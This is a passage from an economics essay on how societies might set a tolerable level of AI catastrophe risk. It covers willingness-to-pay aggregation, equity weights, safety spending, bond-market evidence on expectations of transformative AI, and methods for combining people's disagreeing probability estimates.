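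| Ana | 100 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Ben | 100 | 6.2 | 10 |
| Carla | 200 | 14.4 | 20 |
| David | 200 | 18.4 | 20 |
| Elif | 400 | 56.8 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Four of the five want to continue, but Elif would pay as much to stop as the others together would pay to go on.

Suppose Ana consumes 4 units, Ben and Carla 2 each, and David and Elif 1 each. The weighted average falls to 5.5 and the date moves to 45 years, with a 36% risk, even though nobody's v or ideal date has changed.

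Both dates are efficient, so a society cannot use efficiency to choose between them. If richer people tend to have a higher v, as in Jones's utility functions, the 12-year case is more realistic, and adding up willingness to pay will usually give an earlier date for stopping AI than counting everyone equally on the utilitarian scale.

### Equity weights

An equity weight corrects for an extra pound being worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. With log utility, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c to someone who consumes c. Multiplying each person's amounts by 1/c cancels the influence of their wealth, so the date is 30 years no matter who is rich. Leaving the weights out gives a rich person's utility more influence, as Negishi weights do deliberately in some economic models.

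The British government has a standard formula. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to judging public projects, sets the weight for a group at

(national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group with twice the median gets 0.4. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted results as well. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, dates this edition to February 2026.

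If we treat consumption as income, the British formula gives 35 years when Elif is rich and 26 when Ana is. The formula more than reverses the effect of wealth because its exponent of 1.3 implies that money loses value faster as people get richer than it would with log utility.

The United States briefly had a similar formula with an exponent of 1.4. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, added it in 2023 to Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not*, calculated that a dollar would count as $4.70 for a household with an income of $25,000 and as less than 10 cents for one with $400,000. A January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required the office to revoke the new circular and restore the 2003 version. The office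 did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

Equitable Growth (2023), a research organisation in Washington, supported the weights, partly because ordinary analysis can hide what poor people lose. In its analysis of a 2019 proposal to restrict food assistance, the government listed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer to the Treasury. In *Reforming regulation* (October 2026), Leiserson made a similar complaint, but proposed that agencies stop doing formal cost-benefit analysis of tax and benefit rules.

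Viscusi objects that weights waste money. Under the American formula, protecting a $25,000 house is worth $116,400 if the household's income is also $25,000, while protecting a millionaire's $1 million house is worth $27,000. Giving the poor owner cash would be better for both the owner and the taxpayer. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, adds that redistribution weakens the incentive to earn, an effect that the 2023 circular ignored. Most of the nine official reviewers also thought the distributional changes were ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

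Viscusi's argument is convincing when the government actually pays the cash. In the AI example, Elif could compensate Ana for stopping after 12 years instead of 70. But the Samuelson rule requires only that such payments be possible. If Elif never pays, Ana loses most of the growth she wanted, and her preferences count for little simply because she is poor, which makes the case for weights much stronger.

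American agencies already redistribute in one way, as Viscusi points out in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025). They value every life at the same average, which is 1.9 times what income alone would imply for workers at the 10th percentile. This helps poor people when a rule protects some groups and not others, but it doesn't change the value placed on preventing a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the average multiplied by the number of people equals the sum of the individual values. The dates therefore stay at 12 and 45 years. The weights in the 2023 circular would not have closed the gap either, because the circular exempted the risk of death from them. Applying them only to consumption gains gives 20 and 53 years.

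### Mean and median willingness to pay

Suppose the government can remove a one-off 1% risk of catastrophe before AI development starts. Elif is again the rich one, and Ana's consumption is 100. Ana would pay 3.0, Ben 4.9, Carla 11.6, David 15.4 and Elif 48.8. The mean is 16.7 and the median is 11.6.

If the programme costs 14 per person, or 70 in total, it is worth its cost, because the five would together pay 84 for it. But Ana, Ben and Carla would vote against it. They would also vote against raising the same 70 through a 7% tax on everyone's consumption, because even Carla would give up only 5.8% of hers.

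A government can use the mean to judge whether the programme is worth more than it costs, and the median to judge whether it would win a vote if everyone paid the same. Survey researchers often like the median because a few absurdly large answers hardly affect it, but it can't replace the mean in a cost-benefit analysis. Multiplying the median by five gives 58, and a government that used this figure would reject a programme worth 84.

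### How much to spend on safety

Jones applies the method to safety spending in the 2025 paper that supplied the value of life used earlier. The paper takes the development of AI as given and asks how much of its income a society should spend to make it safer. One representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years and then faces a single risk of extinction. The best amount, x, satisfies

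u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V,

where δ(x) is the remaining risk, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it to the present. The last dollar spent on safety then brings as much expected utility as it would have brought in consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this becomes

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption),

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low figures. With an η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

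The full model assumes that the risk is 1% without spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. It sets relative risk aversion at 2 and the discount rate at about 1% a year, and gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

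| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Future people, equal in number to today's population, also count | 29.5% |

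Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the initial risk is 0.1% and the other baseline assumptions are unchanged, the best choice is to spend nothing. When Jones let the initial risk in the simulations go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

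The 8.1% is an average of the best spending levels across simulations in which the planner knows how large the risk is and how well safety spending works. A real government knows neither and has to choose one amount for all the possibilities, which may differ from that average. The effectiveness of spending is also a guess, and Jones lets it range from useless to almost fully effective. The results are better evidence that large spending could be worthwhile than that 8% is the right amount. Using one representative person also hides disagreement, since people who value life at $5 million and at $15 million would want budgets that differ by a factor of more than two.

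Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the risk of doom, even if its probability is about 1%. That is the planner's limit for removing the risk entirely, so research that might fail would justify a smaller sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. They think democratic governments should rely on it rather than on appeals to the far future, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

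### When the risk is large

HM Treasury's standard value for preventing a death applies only to small changes in risk. The risk from one more year of AI at a 1% annual hazard may be small enough, but the cumulative risk of 26% over 30 years is not.

Suppose all five consume 1 unit today, so the Samuelson rule gives 30 years. If they survive, they will have about 100 units between them. To be as well off as if AI had never started, Ana would need 2.9 units, Ben 5.8, Carla 8.2, David 16.4 and Elif 94.5. These add up to 128 units, which is more than they will have. Although each year passed the test, the gains from the whole programme cannot compensate everyone for its risk.

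This happens because the yearly test assumes that nobody has received compensation for the earlier years. Paying Elif would make her richer, so her caution would count for more. If society actually had to compensate everyone, the programme could last at most about 25 years.

If the risk is high enough, no amount of money can compensate some people for it. If relative risk aversion is 2, Elif's utility is 13 today and can never exceed 14, however much she consumes. She would refuse any risk above one in 14, or 7.1%, which the programme reaches after a little over seven years. Beyond that point the total compensation is infinite, so a rule that requires full compensation gives her a veto. The amount she would pay to avoid the risk is always finite. Choosing between compensation and willingness to pay therefore partly decides whether people have a right to be safe or must buy their safety from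 those who want faster growth.

Compensation that arrives after the gamble is also worthless to anyone who has died, which is why the amounts people demand rise so steeply with the risk. After an extinction, a company can't pay damages and nobody will be left to sue it, so any payment meant to discourage a company from taking the risk has to come beforehand.

### Personal prices and honest answers

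*Samuelson's rule for public goods* (2017) presents Lindahl's personal prices as a way to reach the efficient amount of a public good. In the 12-year case, the prices for one more year come from the table of costs and gains. Ana would pay 5.8, Ben 3.8, Carla 5.6 and David 1.6, and Elif would receive the total of 16.8. At these prices, nobody wants the date to be slightly earlier or later.

To set the prices, the government has to know everyone's v. In a country of millions, the v that one person reports hardly affects the date, but it determines what that person pays or receives. Ana could avoid paying by claiming a v of 8.8, and Elif could collect more by claiming a v above 13. Both would exaggerate their caution, so AI would stop too early.

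If the cautious instead had to pay the others to stop, people would lie in the opposite direction. Elif would claim a lower v to pay less, Ana would do the same to receive more, and AI would run for too long. Basing the payments on income would prevent this, but people with the same income can have very different values of v, and many of them would still want a different date.

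## Reading society's risk tolerance from markets

People have reasons to misreport v when a government asks for it. Bond and share prices come from trades in which people risk their own money, so economists have begun to search these prices for signs that investors expect rapid growth or extinction. Prices provide some evidence about those expectations, but much less about how much risk of extinction anybody would accept.

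### The representative consumer

To connect prices with preferences, economists often imagine a representative agent, a single consumer who receives all of society's consumption and whose choices would produce the prices we observe. This representation is exact if everyone has the same beliefs and markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on consumption in every possible future. They then trade until they all put the same relative value on an extra unit of consumption in each future, so one imaginary person can represent them.

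This person's utility is a weighted sum of real people's utilities. In 1960, the economist Takashi Negishi showed how to find the weights. A planner who divides a fixed total to maximise Σ λᵢ · uᵢ(cᵢ) will move consumption between people until λᵢ · uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the same for everyone. The planner will therefore leave the market's distribution alone if

λᵢ = 1/uᵢ′(cᵢ).

With log utility, u′ is 1/c, so each person's weight equals their consumption. If Elif consumes four times as much as Ana, she has four times Ana's weight. If relative risk aversion is 2, she has sixteen times Ana's weight.

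Negishi weights make any distribution look ideal. Suppose Elif consumes 4 units and Ana 1, and a court transfers three of Elif's units to Ana. Their weights swap too, so the planner again sees no reason to move anything. This doesn't matter to an economist who only wants to explain prices, but anyone who uses the representative consumer to choose a pace for AI either accepts the present distribution of wealth as just or relies on some other policy to correct it. With log utility, Negishi weighting is the same weighting that gave 12 years of AI when Elif was rich and 45 when Ana was.

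### Risks that people can share

The economist Robert Wilson showed in 1968 that a group can sometimes bear a risk that every member would refuse alone. He studied syndicates, groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and divide the payoff. In the version Pratt and Zeckhauser describe, members agree on the probabilities, and all must consent to any departure from the status quo.

Wilson's result is that if a group's members divide a payoff efficiently, the group's absolute risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. Absolute risk tolerance is −u′(c)/u″(c). Unlike the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe, it is an amount of money, and it is larger for people who mind a given gamble less. With log utility, it equals consumption.

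Suppose Ana consumes $30,000 a year and Elif $20,000. A coin toss would either add $20,000 to yearly consumption or take away $14,000. With log utility, only someone who consumes more than about $46,700 would accept. The gamble is as bad as a certain loss of about $1,700 for Ana and $4,500 for Elif. But together they consume $50,000, so if Ana takes three-fifths of the gamble and Elif two-fifths, it is as good as a certain gain of $120 for Ana and $80 for Elif. A hundred people who each consumed $25,000 and split the same gamble equally would value it at $2,942 in total, close to its average payoff of $3,000.

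*Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues, 1986) derives the same sum for an approximate representative agent when everyone holds the same beliefs and prices lead people to choose risk-free consumption. This result helps explain why a stock market can finance ventures that would ruin a single owner.

Ana's v of 3 and Elif's of 13 don't matter in the example because nobody in it can die. People can't divide a risk of extinction among themselves as they can a money loss. If a project carries an 8% chance of catastrophe, Ana can't take 12% and leave Elif with 4%. Nor can anyone insure against it, since neither the insurer nor the customer would survive. Adding people to the group reduces each member's share of a money loss but not their chance of dying in a catastrophe.

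The group can still share the gains. Suppose each of the five people consumes one unit and the project would double total consumption. To accept an 8% risk, Elif would need her consumption to triple, while Ana would need hers to rise by only 30%. The five would need 9.6 units in total and would have 10, so some division could win everyone's consent. At a 10% risk they would need 11.8 units, so no division would satisfy everyone.

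### Why expected growth and expected extinction raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and some would rather borrow. Those who expect to be dead by then also have little reason to save. Both expectations reduce the supply of savings, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

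The Euler equation, the condition for saving the right amount, makes this precise. Saving one more unit today costs u′(c₀) in utility. Next year it returns 1 + r units, where r is the real interest rate, but these are useful only to someone who is alive. If δ is the yearly probability of extinction and β is the weight that people put on next year's utility, then

u′(c₀) = β · (1 − δ) · (1 + r) · E[u′(c₁)],

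where E is the average over the futures in which people survive. With log utility and a known growth rate g, this becomes

1 + r = (1 + g) / (β · (1 − δ)).

The table sets β at 0.99.

| Expected growth per year | Probability of extinction per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 1% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 12.2% |
| 30% | 0% | 31.3% |

Chow and his co-authors treat growth of 30% a year as the benchmark for transformative AI, and their own approximation also gives an interest rate of about 31%. Uncertainty about future wealth instead lowers the rate, because it leads people to save more as a precaution.

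The equation contains marginal utility but not the level of utility, so v does not appear in it. Ana's utility is 3 + ln c and Elif's is 13 + ln c, and for both an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c. If they have the same consumption and beliefs, they will buy the same bonds at the same price, even though Ana wants 70 years of AI and Elif wants none. The wages people demand for dangerous jobs do depend on v, because workers can refuse the danger, whereas bond buyers face the same chance of extinction whether or not they buy.

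The evidence linking expected growth to real interest rates is fairly good. Using surveys of professional forecasters, Chow and colleagues find that an extra percentage point of expected growth is associated with a real interest rate 0.2 to 1 percentage points higher, with an average of about half a point. But changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in rates. For extinction risk, they rely mostly on studies of personal danger. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. They found little research on dangers that threaten a whole population.

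In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks this shows that investors do not confidently expect growth of 10% or 30% soon, but he also thinks an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in rates.

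A modest risk of extinction would be just as hard to detect. In the formula above, a rate of 2.75% fits expected growth of 1% and an extinction risk of 0.7% a year, which adds up to 19% over 30 years. It also fits expected growth of 1.7% and no extinction risk.

### Bond yields around model releases

Many things besides AI affect interest rates, so a more promising approach is to examine how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields (the returns that buyers of the bonds receive) fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. This happened with both ordinary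 and inflation-linked bonds.

To check whether chance could explain the fall in yields, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30. They then divided the releases by whether the typical forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier and showed no significant change around the other 13.

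The interest-rate argument predicts the opposite if good news about AI makes people expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction. To explain this in a model with one representative consumer, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, that chance would fall by a total of 2.9 points, so investors would need to have started with a yearly probability at least that high, nearly three times Jones's hazard rate.

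A change in extinction risk cannot be the whole explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk would not affect the ratio of their prices. But Andrews and Farboodi find that the ratio changed for longer-maturity bonds.

Other explanations don't require pessimism about growth. Caleb Maresca's model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has many different households instead of one representative consumer. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to consume less. The result depends heavily on the model's details. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI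 Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth that would give them control of AI labour, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that good news about AI may also make government debt safer because a faster-growing economy pays more tax. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear matching change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which counts against this explanation. Björkegren (2025) found another puzzle in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

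Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a blog post on the first version, answered its title question with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously. The fall in yields is reasonable evidence that AI news matters to bond buyers, but it doesn't show whether they are hopeful or afraid, and 30 releases with overlapping windows are a small sample.

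### AI shares as insurance

Fear of AI, as well as optimism about it, could produce high share prices for AI companies, as Chen (2026) shows in *Hedging the Singularity*. In Chen's model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half, but the typical household's consumption falls by a quarter because the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. The household can't invest in those companies, so it buys publicly traded AI shares, which do well when its consumption falls.

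If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year and carries no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If one in five such advances causes extinction, these ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because shares offer no protection against extinction and so are worth less as insurance.

In another example, a household permanently gives up 1% of its consumption to block AI, even though an advance is more likely to help than hurt it. If it could buy shares in the private companies, it would let AI go ahead. Some opposition to AI may therefore come from fear of an income loss that people can't insure against, rather than from a low tolerance for catastrophe.

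Chen's figures illustrate a mechanism and do not test it against individual share prices. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen's preface warns that the general result about blocking AI is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. But the model still shows that a rising share price needn't mean that investors welcome AI. Even Elif might buy AI shares if she expects development to continue whatever she does, because they would make her richer in the futures where she survives.

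Chow and colleagues give other reasons to distrust share prices as a guide. Governments might take over a company that developed transformative AI, or a company without public shares might develop it first. Faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today, so even good news could lower share prices.

### From prices to tolerance

Suppose investors correctly expect growth of 10% and a hazard of 1% a year, and the real rate is 12.2%. An economist who sees only the rate could equally conclude that they expect growth of 2% and a hazard of 8.2%. A different β or attitude to risk could also explain the rate. Telling these possibilities apart requires outside evidence about beliefs or preferences, and none of the possibilities provides any information about v.

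Companies' spending seems to support a different conclusion from bond prices. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi describe the Wachters' result as implying high expected growth with great uncertainty. The managers making these investments may be more optimistic than bond buyers. They may also fear losing a race, in which case their spending is weak evidence of the risk they would choose for society.

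Investors are not a representative sample of the public. Someone with no savings has almost no influence on bond prices, while a pension fund or a billionaire has a lot. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe, but many of them could hold that view without making a trade that reflected it.

Shareholders' financial losses are also a tiny part of what a catastrophe would destroy. If a company is worth $1 trillion, an extra 1% chance of extinction lowers the value of its shares by about $10 billion. At $10 million per life, the 340 million people in the United States would pay about $34 trillion to avoid the same risk, or 3,400 times as much. A project that creates this risk but adds $20 billion to the company's value if people survive will therefore raise its share price. The shareholders would die too, but selling their shares wouldn't make them safer,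 so their fear of death need not lower the price.

The best defence of market evidence is that traders, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong. A trader who thinks long-term rates are too low can sell borrowed bonds now and buy them back more cheaply if rates rise. The chance to profit gives well-informed people a reason to correct mistaken prices, which makes markets a useful check on confident predictions of rapid growth.

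The incentive is weaker for predictions of extinction. Someone who bets on it can't collect afterwards, and profits beforehand only if other investors come to fear it too. They could instead borrow heavily and spend the money first, but lenders want security and regular payments. Bond prices may therefore respond too little to a danger that well-informed people take seriously.

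## When people disagree about the probability of catastrophe

The five people in the example all put the hazard rate at 1% a year. Real estimates range from nearly zero to near certainty, so two people with the same risk tolerance can want opposite policies. To combine its members' views, a society therefore has to combine their beliefs as well as their preferences. If Ana puts the risk at 1% and Elif puts it at 50%, at least one of them is wrong, whereas it is hard to call a preference mistaken.

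### Estimates from surveys and forecasting panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) about the future of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

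| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about risk is therefore disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The experts also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. If people's answers are consistent, the probabilities they give for an event that kills nearly everyone can be no higher than the figures in the table.

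Individual answers vary far more than these medians suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no time limit. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. If a one-off doubling of consumption carried a 5% risk, all five people in the example would accept it, since the lowest limit, Elif's, is 5.1%. Only Ana would accept it if the risk were 16.2%.

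The average also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The question was slightly different, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from people who work in AI. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which implies a hazard rate of at least about 1% a year. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That implies a hazard rate of about 0.4 a year, and at that rate none of the five would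 want any AI development.

These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods and conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include lesser disasters, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Laypeople are not consistently more worried about AI than experts are. In the September 2026 poll that The Express Tribune reported, 17% of US adults called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. But in the forecasting panel, the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

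Older studies suggest that discussion doesn't easily close such gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, which would make people even less willing to change their minds.

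Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. Kauk asked 241 models the researchers' question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys. A government that treated the models' answer as a neutral estimate would be relying on a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

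### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of US national security experts. Most thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Some may expect a large risk and tolerate a fairly large one, while others may expect a small risk and tolerate almost none. These two groups give the same answer but would disagree if they had the same information.

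Suppose Ann and Bob must decide whether to launch an AI system. Both assign a utility of 0 to catastrophe and 1 to the status quo. Ann expects a 50% risk of catastrophe and values success at 1.9, so the launch is worth 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 to her. Bob expects a 1% risk but values success at only 1.005, so the launch is worth 0.99 × 1.005 = 0.995 to him. Both values are below 1, so both refuse, and under the Pareto principle society should refuse too.

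Now suppose a planner averages the two risks, which gives 25.5%, and adds up the utilities. The launch is worth

0.745 × (1.9 + 1.005) = 2.16,

compared with 2 for the present, so society launches a system that neither of its members wants. Ann's large benefit, which she thought too risky to pursue, now comes with half the risk she feared. At 25.5%, Ann would gain 0.42 from the launch and Bob would lose 0.25.

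In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2015) argues that society need not respect people's agreement on what to do when they don't also agree on why. He objected that the Pareto principle treats both kinds of agreement the same way. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. The economist Xiangyu Qu recounts another example, a duel that both parties want because each expects to gain at the other's expense.

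Ann and Bob's agreement is less suspicious than the duellists'. If the duellists shared the same estimate of who would win, at least one of them would probably back out. Ann and Bob would both still refuse if they shared any estimate of the risk above 47.4%. Their agreement depends on a mistake only if the true risk is below 47.4%, because Ann is then refusing something that would benefit her.

### When averaging overrules a unanimous yes

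Averaging can also overrule people who all want to go ahead, but not if everyone's present life counts equally. Let q be a person's estimate of the chance of survival and s the utility they would get from success, with the present again at 1. They accept if q · s is at least 1, so anyone who accepts must have an s of at least 1/q. For n people who all accept, the planner's total is therefore at least

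(average of q) × (sum of 1/q).

This is never less than n, the value of the present, because the average of a set of positive numbers, times the average of their reciprocals, is at least 1. A pessimist accepts only if the gain is very large, and averaging makes that gain look more likely.

The guarantee disappears when present lives have different weights. Suppose Bob now expects a 2% risk and values success at 1.05, while Ann expects 40% and values it at 1.8. The launch is worth 1.03 to Bob and 1.08 to Ann, so both accept. If Bob's utility counts ten times as much as Ann's, the planner uses the average risk of 21% and gets

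0.79 × (10 × 1.05 + 1.8) = 9.7,

compared with 11 for the present. Society refuses. With equal weights, the launch would be worth 2.25 compared with 2, and society would accept.

Unequal weights of this kind can come from the choice of scale, without any favouritism. On the scale where a proportional rise in consumption counts equally for everyone, Elif's present life has more than four times the weight of Ana's. A planner who uses that scale and averages beliefs may therefore refuse a programme that everyone supports. This can't happen in a single choice between launching and staying put if the planner uses the scale where being alive today counts equally for everyone.

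### The impossibility results

Harsanyi's theorem avoids these conflicts by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities. In 1979, the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser asked whether a group could do without that assumption. They considered methods that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its utilities only from its members' utilities. They also required the method to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option if everyone prefers another. They proved that a method can meet these conditions for every possible group only if it always adopts one particular person's beliefs.

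Mongin (1995) proved that the conflict can arise even for one fixed group of people if their beliefs and utilities differ enough. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) describe the general problem as an impossibility that arises when people differ in both.

To see why, suppose Ann and Bob, with their original beliefs, could each give up a unit of utility that they will enjoy only if the world survives, in return for a smaller amount today. Ann would accept anything above 0.5, and Bob anything above 0.99. Neither exchange affects the other person, so the Pareto principle requires society to agree with each of them about their own exchange. But a society that maximises expected utility has only one probability of catastrophe, which would have to be 50% for it to agree with Ann and 1% for it to agree with Bob. Society must therefore stop maximising expected utility, weaken the Pareto principle,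 or ignore either Ann or Bob.

### Weaker versions of the Pareto principle

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) apply the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. If everyone prefers one option in such a choice, society must prefer it too. They show that society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

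This restricted condition doesn't apply to Ann and Bob's launch, because they disagree about the risk. Society may overrule them, but it doesn't have to. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so someone has to choose them, and the weights on beliefs can differ from those on utilities. Society refuses the launch if Ann's estimate gets more than about 62% of the weight on beliefs, because the pooled risk is then above 31.2%.

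*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that agreement about probabilities can also be misleading. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a risk of 1%. Each then sees the result of a different, independent safety test and raises their estimate to 10%. If success is worth 1.2 to each of them, both want to launch, so under the restricted condition society should go ahead. But each test multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 11, so if Ann and Bob compared results, both would put the risk at 55% and refuse. The paper argues that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to combine their private information.

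Another approach, proposed in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), ranks one option above another only if everyone prefers it and there is a single probability that would give everyone reason to prefer it, even if nobody believes that probability. The condition is meant to exclude trades that look good to both sides only because they disagree about the facts.

For example, Bob could lend Ann 1 unit today, and Ann could repay 1.5 if the world survives. Ann expects to repay 0.75 on average, and Bob expects to receive about 1.49. Both would sign, but if they valued each unit equally, no shared probability of survival could make the loan profitable for both, so it isn't an improvement under the no-betting condition.

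The same no-betting condition supports Ann and Bob's refusal to launch, because both would refuse at a shared risk of 50%. It never overrides a unanimous answer in a simple launch decision. If everyone refuses at their own estimate, they would all refuse at the group's highest estimate, and if everyone accepts, they would all accept at the lowest. Because the catastrophe is bad for everybody, nobody has a reason to bet on it against the others. A society that accepts the condition therefore cannot also average Ann's and Bob's beliefs and launch.

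The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a belief-neutral criterion in 2014. By this criterion, one policy is better than another only if it does better under every weighted average of people's beliefs. Qu lists the three among economists who think society might gain from restricting trades that rest on conflicting beliefs.

For Ann and Bob, the averages run from 1% to 50%. If the criterion uses the sum of their utilities, the launch is worth 2.88 at a risk of 1% and 1.45 at 50%, compared with 2 for the present. The launch is better at some of these probabilities and worse at others, so the criterion doesn't rank the options. This seems a fair description of what a planner knows, but the planner still has to decide whether to launch.

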